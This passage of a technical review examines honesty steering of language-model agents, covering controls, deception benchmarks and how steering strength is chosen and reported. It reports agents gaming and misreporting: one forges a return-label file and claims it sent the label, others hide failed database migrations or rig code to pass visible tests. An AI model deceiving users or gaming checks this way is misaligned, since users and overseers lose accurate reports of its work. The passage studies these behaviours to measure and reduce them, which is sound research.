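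The researchers first varied the agent's honesty without steering, by giving it different personalities in the prompt. They plotted these agents' honesty against their sales to find the Pareto frontier, the line through the results that no other result beats on both scores. They then steered the same agents with coefficients of up to 0.5 and plotted how each one's scores changed.

Steering towards honesty made the agents more honest and worse at selling, but they generally still sold more than unsteered agents with the same honesty score. Suppose an agent scores 5 for both honesty and sales, and steering moves it to 7 for honesty and 4.5 for sales. If an unsteered agent with an honesty score of 7 scores only 4 for sales, the steered agent's half-point drop is no more than its added honesty would explain. If steering had badly damaged the agents' skills, they would have sold less than equally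 honest unsteered agents.

This result may make steering look better than it is, for two reasons. The researchers tried several coefficients, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than a single result even if steering has no effect. The comparison also depends on the prompts, because a personality that makes an agent honest might also make it timid. The frontier would then understate what a capable honest seller can do, and steering could reduce skill somewhat without the loss showing in the plot.

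Huan and colleagues also ran MMLU with the same vector:

| Steering | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards lying, 0.5 | 57.1% |
| None | 61.3% |
| Towards honesty, 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Towards honesty, 1.0 | 59.7% |

Lying can't raise a score on an exam with fixed answers, so the loss of about 2 points under honesty steering looks like a small loss of ability. The 4-point loss under steering towards lying is ambiguous, because the model may have lost ability or may be giving wrong answers when it knows the right ones.

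### Controls that separate the two causes

An unsteered agent with an instruction to be honest is the most direct control for the price of honesty. The total drop in score then splits into two parts:

unsteered − steered = (unsteered − prompted) + (prompted − steered)

The first part is how much honesty lowers the score when the activations are left alone, and the second is how much further steering lowers it. Suppose that impostors told to be honest, without steering, won 12% of games. Honesty would then account for 39 points of the 46-point drop under StTP, and lost skill or some other side effect would account for the other 7. Herbster and colleagues didn't run such impostors, so no one can do this calculation with their results.

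The split works only if the prompted agent is about as honest as the steered one. *AI-LieDar* (2024) found that agents told to be truthful still deceived at times. If the prompted impostors lied in a third of their meetings and the steered ones never did, part of the remaining 7 points would still be the price of honesty. Trying several prompts, as in the sales experiment, makes it easier to find a match. (Huan and colleagues summarise *AI-LieDar* as finding that truthfulness can lower utility by 15%, and that study changed only the prompts.)

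A matched random vector, like those in Pinto's tests, would show how much of the drop comes from general disturbance. This control takes more care with a gated method, because the size of the push differs from token to token. For StTP, the control could keep the same threshold and the same distance but move each token along a random direction r̂ of length 1:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)r̂ if ρ < m

The gate still uses the position ρ along the honesty direction, so at any point in the text the control changes the same tokens that StTP would, and by the same amount. If impostors steered in this way still won about half of their games, general disturbance could not explain the drop to 5%. But this control can't rule out that the honesty direction itself harms skill. For example, an honesty vector could make an agent worse at planning while random vectors of the same length did not.

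Tasks where lying brings no advantage fill that gap. If the honesty vector lowers an agent's score on such a task, greater honesty can't be the reason. The tasks should resemble the agent's real work and, like Mittal's chains of tool calls, be neither too easy nor too hard for the unsteered agent.

### Scoring the report and the work separately

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that could support most of these comparisons, although the paper used it to test only unsteered models. The benchmark has 477 tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, shopping and payments. Each task puts the agent under some pressure to mislead its user. In one, a notice threatens the agent's future eligibility if it makes the payment the user requested. Each task also has a clean version with the same objective but without the pressure.

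Each run gets two separate verdicts. A program checks the state of the applications to see whether the agent did what the user asked. A judge model compares the agent's statements with the record of tool results and looks for three kinds of deception: false claims, evasive wording about a known problem, and omission of an important fact the agent already knew. An agent that fails and admits it therefore gets a low task score but doesn't count as deceptive.

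The second verdict depends on the order of events. The agent counts as knowing a command's result only from the next turn, because it wrote its message before the command ran. The migration agent would not be concealing anything if it wrote at step 9 that it was about to move all 80,000 records, but it would be concealing the missing records if it left them out at step 40.

One case shows why a task score needs this second verdict. Two agents were each asked to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. The other wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. If steering made it behave like the first, the drop in its score would look like a loss of skill.

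To test a vector on this benchmark, a researcher could run both versions of every task with and without steering. Suppose steering lowers success from 80% to 77% on the clean tasks and from 60% to 50% on the pressured tasks. The 3-point drop on the clean tasks estimates lost skill, and the other 7 points of the drop on the pressured tasks may come from greater honesty. This assumes that lost skill lowers success equally in both versions. It might lower success more on the pressured tasks, because some of them include corrupted files or strict query limits that make them harder for any agent.

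Three details of the benchmark would need attention in a steering experiment:

- The deception rate leaves out runs without a clear verdict, which made up about 15% of the runs for GPT-6 Astra. If steering made reports muddled, more runs might drop out, and the rate could fall without any gain in honesty.
- An agent can finish before the pressure arrives. When Zhang and colleagues delayed a notice to turn 15, only 9 of 24 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash received it. A vector that shortened runs could make an agent look more honest just because it met less pressure.
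- Rerunning only the tasks on which an agent has already lied exaggerates any improvement, because some of those lies would not recur anyway. The test should include every task.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with 1,532 pairs. The two versions of each task have the same facts, tools and budgets, but only one adds an inducement to deceive. In coding tasks, the agent can see some tests but not others. This could help separate honesty from skill, because an agent that rigs its code to pass the visible tests gains nothing on the hidden ones. If honesty steering stopped the rigging, scores would fall on the visible tests and hold steady on the hidden ones. If it damaged the agent's programming, both would probably fall.

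Researchers also shouldn't assume that agents don't lie in neutral tasks. Claude Opus 5 was judged deceptive in 58% of the long tasks without an inducement and in 83% with one. In *AgentDecept*, the judge found no deception in any of the same model's 472 runs with a clear verdict, even under pressure. The benchmarks use different tasks and different judge models, so a deception rate on one is weak evidence about the rate on the other. Researchers should test steered and unsteered agents on the same tasks with the same judge. They also need to check the agents' reports on neutral tasks before treating a lower score there as lost skill.

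### The failed migration with controls

In a clean version of the migration task, the script would move all 80,000 records. In a faulty version, it would again stop with 19,000 missing, but the agent would have a way to repair the migration. The researcher would compare the new database with the old one record by record instead of only counting records, because an agent could reach the right total by adding 19,000 blank ones, much as the agent in the cabinet task made its own label.

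The table gives invented results for four versions of the agent. "Claimed success" is the share of faulty migrations that a grader who trusted the final report would pass. It includes real repairs and any failures the agent hides.

| Agent | Clean task completed | Faulty task repaired | Failures admitted | Claimed success on faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 40% | 30% | 82% |
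| Told to be honest | 95% | 40% | 80% | 52% |
| Random vector | 92% | 38% | 30% | 81% |
| Honesty vector | 85% | 30% | 80% | 44% |

The unsteered agent repairs 40% of the migrations and hides 70% of its failures (42% of all migrations), so its reported success is 82%. Under the honesty vector, reported success falls to 44%, and a grader who trusted the reports might conclude that steering had ruined the agent. The instruction to be honest produces 30 points of that 38-point drop without reducing the number of repairs. The other 8 points come from repairs that the steered agent failed to make and then mostly admitted.

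The 10-point drops in repairs and on the clean task, where the agent has no failure to hide, reflect lost skill. The random vector lowers these scores by only 2 and 3 points, so most of the loss comes from the honesty direction rather than the strength of the steering. Given these results, the instruction would be the better choice, since it makes the agent just as honest without lowering its performance.

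An honest agent might also stop at step 10 and ask the user what to do about the missing records. If nobody answers, the run ends with fewer repairs, and the lower score in the table would look like lost skill. A simulated user who tells the agent to continue would avoid that error.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, such an experiment would need about 140 runs for each version of the agent. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% would take about 350. It would be better to spread the runs over many different tasks, because repeating one migration task hundreds of times would reveal little about other work.

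## How studies choose and report the steering coefficient

An experiment like the failed migration has to choose a steering strength, and its results apply only to that strength. Coefficients from earlier papers are a poor guide because their units differ and most researchers chose them by looking at short replies.

### What one unit of steering means

Steering adds a vector to each token's residual vector, and the length of what is added is the steering coefficient α times the length of the steering vector, so α alone does not show how strong the steering was. Suppose two papers both use α = 4 at a layer where residual vectors have a length of about 80. If one paper's steering vector has length 4 and the other's has length 0.5, the first adds a vector of length 16, about 20% of the residual vector's length, and the second adds one of length 2, about 2.5%.

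The table shows what α = 1 means in four methods from earlier sections.

| Method | What α = 1 means |
|---|---|
| Uniform steering, Herbster and colleagues | The gap between average honest and dishonest answers, measured along the honesty direction |
| StTP, Herbster and colleagues | A target one standard deviation beyond the average honest answer |
| CAA, Liscio and colleagues | The whole difference between the average activations of two sets of labelled texts |
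| Agent vectors, Yap | A sum of feature directions, whose length depends on a classifier's weights |

The first and third rows use different units even on the same data, although they look alike. The gap along the honesty direction equals the length of the full difference vector multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions. At the average similarities from Herbster and colleagues, one unit of their uniform steering is about 94% of a CAA unit on Llama and 80% on Qwen.

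The number of examples used to build a vector can also change its length, and therefore how much a given coefficient adds to the activations. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) built vectors for a vegan persona from datasets of different sizes. Vectors from larger datasets tolerated larger coefficients, but the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew. An average over a few examples includes accidental differences, which make the vector longer. If the trait contributes a length of 4 and the accidental differences contribute a length of 3 at right angles, the vector has a length of 5. With many more examples, the accidental differences would mostly average out and the length would be barely more than 4. Part of the increase in the coefficient may therefore only make up for a shorter vector.

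A more comparable unit is the push as a share of the residual vector's length:

share = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Vitenko's method sets this share directly, but most papers on steering don't report the lengths needed to work it out.

### A figure with two readings

Yap reports that steering the agent on tool use at α = 3 added "12.8×" the residual stream's "RMS norm", but does not define that term. RMS (root mean square) normally means the typical size of a single coordinate, though the phrase could also refer to the length of the whole vector. The residual vector in this model has 2,048 coordinates, so its length is √2048, or about 45, times its RMS.

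The tool-use vector has a length of 23.84, so steering at α = 3 adds a vector of length 71.5. Dividing 71.5 by 12.8 gives an RMS norm of about 5.6. If 5.6 is the typical size of one coordinate, the residual vector has a length of about 253, and the added vector is 28% as long. If 5.6 is the length of the whole residual vector, the added vector is 12.8 times as long.

The 28% reading is more plausible because it follows the usual meaning of RMS and better fits the agent's behaviour. The agent still made tool calls in 74% of runs, whereas adding a vector nearly 13 times as long as the residual vector would have left very little of the original content.

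Even 28% is only a rough figure, because Yap seems to have used one RMS value, 5.6, for both vectors, although the deference vector acts at layer 15 and the tool-use vector at layer 21. Yap gives a second ratio, 10.2, for the deference vector in a sentence about its collapse at α = 3. Since that vector's length is 28.54, the ratio implies an RMS value of 5.6 only if α was 2. Activations at the two layers probably differ in size, because the paper scales its autoencoders' learning rates inversely to activation size, and the rate at layer 21 is half the rate at layer 15.

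Even if studies used a common unit, different vectors would not be equally safe at the same coefficient. The agent stopped calling tools altogether with the autonomy vector at α = 5, which added about 21% of the residual vector's length if the 28% reading is right.

### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the effects of α in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and tokens from that group are more likely to come next. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens, with no layers or attention.

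They assume that the model has learnt the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They build the steering vector by subtracting averages, as in CAA. Steering then reweights the next-token probabilities:

steered probability of z ∝ original probability of z × exp(α × M(z))

M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely token z is in contexts with the concept than in those without it. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the probabilities still have to be rescaled to sum to 1.

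Suppose the migration agent has written "The migration" and is choosing the next word, with "failed" and "stopped" as the honest options. These values are invented:

| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed | 2 | 5% | 29% | 65% | 95% |
| stopped | 1 | 15% | 32% | 26% | 5% |
| ran | 0 | 30% | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| succeeded | −1 | 50% | 15% | 2% | 0% |

A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is higher than the average M of the tokens the model might write. That average also rises with α, so "stopped" gains probability at first and then loses it to "failed". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller coefficients than tokens inside it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest M, which only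 fall.

The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. In the example, the combined probability of the two honest words rises from 20% to 62%, then to 91% and nearly 100%. The best values of α are somewhere in the middle, where an honest word is likely but the model still has more than one word to choose from.

To measure the cost of steering, they use cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. For small coefficients, the increase is approximately

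½ × α² × average variance of M

The variance in each context is taken over the possible next tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. When α is small, the cost grows with its square, so doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example raises the cost from about 0.004 to about 0.016.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms a model's overall performance, which follows if the model is perfectly trained and is predicting the kind of text it was trained on. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task. For example, the vectors that Zhao and colleagues extracted from past runs raised an agent's success at simulated household tasks.

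The reweighting formula also suggests that steering could break a command suddenly. Where only one token is right, such as a closing bracket, the model may give that token nearly all the probability. The variance of M is then close to zero, so mild steering does almost no harm. But if a wrong token starts with a probability of one in a million and its M is 5 higher than the right token's, its probability rises to about 0.015% at α = 1, 2% at α = 2 and 77% at α = 3. Testing only at α = 1 and α = 2 would give little warning of this failure.

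Real transformers have many layers and rescale the residual vector before using it. For these models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove results only for the limit as α becomes very large, where the next-token scores depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Cross-entropy then levels off because stronger steering no longer changes the output.

One study tested its predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. On every model, cross-entropy rose as the steering coefficient α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large values. The concept's frequency in the generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where strong steering made a punctuation mark the most likely next token.

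The concepts included lying but not honesty. At α = 200, the most likely next words under the lying vector included "thieves" and "truth", so the vector had apparently captured lying as a topic as well as a behavior. An honesty vector could have the same flaw and make an agent talk about honesty without disclosing anything.

The paper recommends searching for a coefficient in two steps:

1. Find the largest coefficient that does not yet cause clear degeneration, such as a few tokens taking nearly all the probability or an output that no longer depends on the prompt.
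2. Below that limit, choose the coefficient with the strongest trait whose cost stays within a set budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

This takes less work than trying coefficients blindly, but the theory covers only a single next token and leaves out what happens when steered text becomes part of the model's input. It also predicts that the best coefficient varies with context, and an agent encounters many contexts in one episode.

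### Three rules for choosing a coefficient

Herbster and colleagues use a rule much like the second step. They consider only combinations of layer, coefficient and token positions that keep at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model with the honest prompt, and choose the one with the highest trait score. On Llama, the baseline coherence is 95, so the minimum is 85.5, and StTP passed narrowly with 87.

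The researchers describe 50 scenarios for building the honesty vector and 112 for testing it, but no third set for choosing the settings. The scores on the 112 scenarios probably come from the same runs that guided the choice, which would make them slightly too high. If five coefficients were equally good and each average had an error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 3 points better than it was. The search over layers could add a little more. This bias is small compared with the honesty gains of 38 to 53 points on Llama. It does not affect the results on MASK or the five-turn conversations, because the researchers fixed the settings before running those tests.

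In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) fix coherence instead and compare how much of the trait each method achieves. They search for the coefficient α that gives an average coherence of 80 out of 100, starting with the range from 0 to 10. If coherence at α = 5 is above 80, they try 7.5 next, and otherwise 2.5. They keep halving the range until it is 0.01 wide, which takes about ten tests, and then estimate the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80 from the nearest results on either side. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as α rises.

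They tuned other settings on two traits, apathy and humour, and evaluated the methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. But they don't describe separate questions for the coefficient search, so they seem to have used the same answers to choose α and to score the traits. This is less of a problem than if they had searched for the highest trait score, because they chose α by coherence alone and so couldn't favour a coefficient that got a high trait score by luck.

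The results depend heavily on the chosen level of coherence. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8 for the traits at a coherence of 80 when steered with a vector made by subtracting average activations. The score fell to 30.2 when the researchers required the same coherence as prompting, which scored 95.7.

The coherence scores in these two studies also measure different things. The judge in Heyman and Vandeputte checks whether an answer shows that the model understood the question, while the judge in Herbster and colleagues rates only the form of the text. An answer that reads well but misunderstands the question could pass the second threshold but fail the first.

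Liscio and colleagues tried three coefficients on each model and chose the smallest one with a clear effect on the values the model expresses, which was α = 3 for Qwen3-14B and α = 4 for both Llama models. They call this choice a convention and do not claim it is the best setting. Each chosen coefficient has the same coherence score in the sweep and in the main results, so they chose α on the same conversations that they report.

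Choosing the smallest effective coefficient works only if the effect grows with α, and in this study it did not always do so. Steering Llama-3.1-70B towards security with CAA gave average probe readings of 0.19 at α = 3, −0.03 at α = 4 and 0.29 at α = 5. Negative readings mean security, so only α = 4 gave an average on the intended side, and the differences between the averages were small compared with the variation between scenarios.

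### What happens as the coefficient rises

Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, famous people and kinds of misconduct such as deception. A typical trait became stronger at small coefficients, peaked at a low to moderate one and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Misconduct and personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than styles and personas did. (Steering towards deception may not peak at the same coefficient as steering towards honesty.)

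In the theory, the target concept keeps becoming more likely as α rises. The two results are compatible because the theory adds up the probabilities of single tokens, whereas the judge in Bas and Novak looks for a trait in a whole answer. An answer that has turned into repetition may no longer express the trait.

Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with roughly 80 for prompting. Steered models often dropped the question and turned to the steered behaviour. The average may include coefficients that nobody would use in practice, so it doesn't measure how much relevance drops at a sensible setting. Relevance is still worth tracking in agents, because an agent could write well about honesty while neglecting the migration it was asked to do.

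Liscio and colleagues ran their sweep over whole ten-turn conversations about ten dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a freer but riskier one. They ran every combination five times. These are the average coherence scores for Llama-3.1-8B under CAA when the user argued for the same value:

| Steered towards | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 92.4 | 91.0 | 69.4 |
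| Security | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
| Universalism | 87.6 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Power | 92.9 | 84.8 | 58.4 |

At α = 4, steering towards security and universalism caused the collapses described earlier, but at α = 3 all four directions look safe. Raising α from 4 to 5 when steering towards security barely changed the average probe reading, which moved from −0.33 to −0.35.

The selection rules give different coefficients when applied to this table. The second column lists the largest tested coefficient that keeps at least 90% of the unsteered coherence, and the third uses linear interpolation between tested values to estimate the coefficient at which coherence would cross 80.

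| Steered towards | At least 90% of baseline coherence | Coherence of 80 | Used by Liscio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Security | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Universalism | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Power | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |

The two rules that limit the loss of coherence would have avoided both collapses, because they allow a different coefficient for each direction. The rule based on a clear effect does not depend on coherence. It suits a study of how steering fails but would be a poor way to set up a working agent.

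The strength needed also depends on the model's existing tendencies. Without steering, all three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the model followed whichever matched this tendency in 39 of 48 cases. An honesty vector may similarly need a larger coefficient when the agent's instructions or training favour concealment.

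Liscio and colleagues also measured how much the probe reading changed from one turn to the next. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed least in the conversations where CAA had made the text collapse, by 0.13 to 0.20 per turn, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods. Looping text produces nearly the same reading every time, so a constant honesty score over forty steps could come from an agent that is repeating itself.

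### From single replies to episodes

Testing only single replies can miss damage that takes several turns to appear. In the sweep by Liscio and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.1 for coherence under scaled CAA towards security at α = 4. If every conversation scored 92 until it began to loop and 10 afterwards, this average would correspond to about eight good turns followed by two bad ones. In that case, a test of the first five replies would have shown no problem.

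The first reply can also be unrepresentative of later ones. In one set of conversations, a system prompt asked Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. The probe reading was 2.10 at the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Steering did not cause this drop, which probably occurred because the model's own preference showed strongly in its answer to the opening question. A researcher who chose a coefficient from first replies would therefore be relying on readings unlike those from later turns.

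The results also depend on what the user writes. The average of 74.1 under scaled CAA comes from conversations where the user agreed with the steering, and it fell to 60.7 when the user argued for self-direction. None of these sweeps included tool results, though an agent's tools contribute far more text than its user does.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a coefficient of 3 was safe and 4 caused a collapse, so the margin for error was at most one third. In Pinto's refusal tests, moving from chat to an agent shifted the EC50 by about a fifth on the same model, and in the opposite direction on several others. A shift of that size could use up most of the margin or leave the steering too weak to matter.

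Tests on single replies can also miss rare errors that steering causes, such as an occasional invalid tool call, even though these errors can spoil many long episodes.

The two-step search could be adapted to episodes. A researcher could first test coefficients on single turns in the agent's own format and rule out those that make the text incoherent. The researcher would then test the remaining three or four on whole episodes from a set of tuning tasks, with one limit on the loss of task success where lying brings no advantage and another on the loss of coherence in the last third of the episode. Results for the chosen coefficient would then be reported on new tasks. If no coefficient made the agent honest enough within both limits, that would also be a useful result.

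### What a report needs

To reproduce a steering experiment on an agent, or compare it with another one, a reader needs these details:

- **Layer and token positions.** The report should state whether steering covers the system prompt, the tool results, the agent's reasoning and its final message, because earlier experiments gave very different results for different positions.
- **Vector and residual lengths.** Both should come from the steered layer, with residual lengths from early and late steps, so that a reader can check whether the push became diluted.
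- **Cache handling.** The report should state whether the software keeps the keys and values of steered tokens, and whether steering is on when it rebuilds them after shortening the history.
- **The choice of coefficient.** This includes the selection rule, the tasks used to apply it, and the judge's instructions if the rule depends on a coherence score.
- **The full dose-response curve.** Honesty, coherence and task success need separate curves that include α = 0 and the coefficients that broke the text. A matched random vector needs its own curves.
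- **Results by step.** Honesty, valid tool calls and repetition should appear for each step or group of steps, along with the number of episodes still running at that point, because the episodes that reach step 40 may differ from those that ended at step 10.
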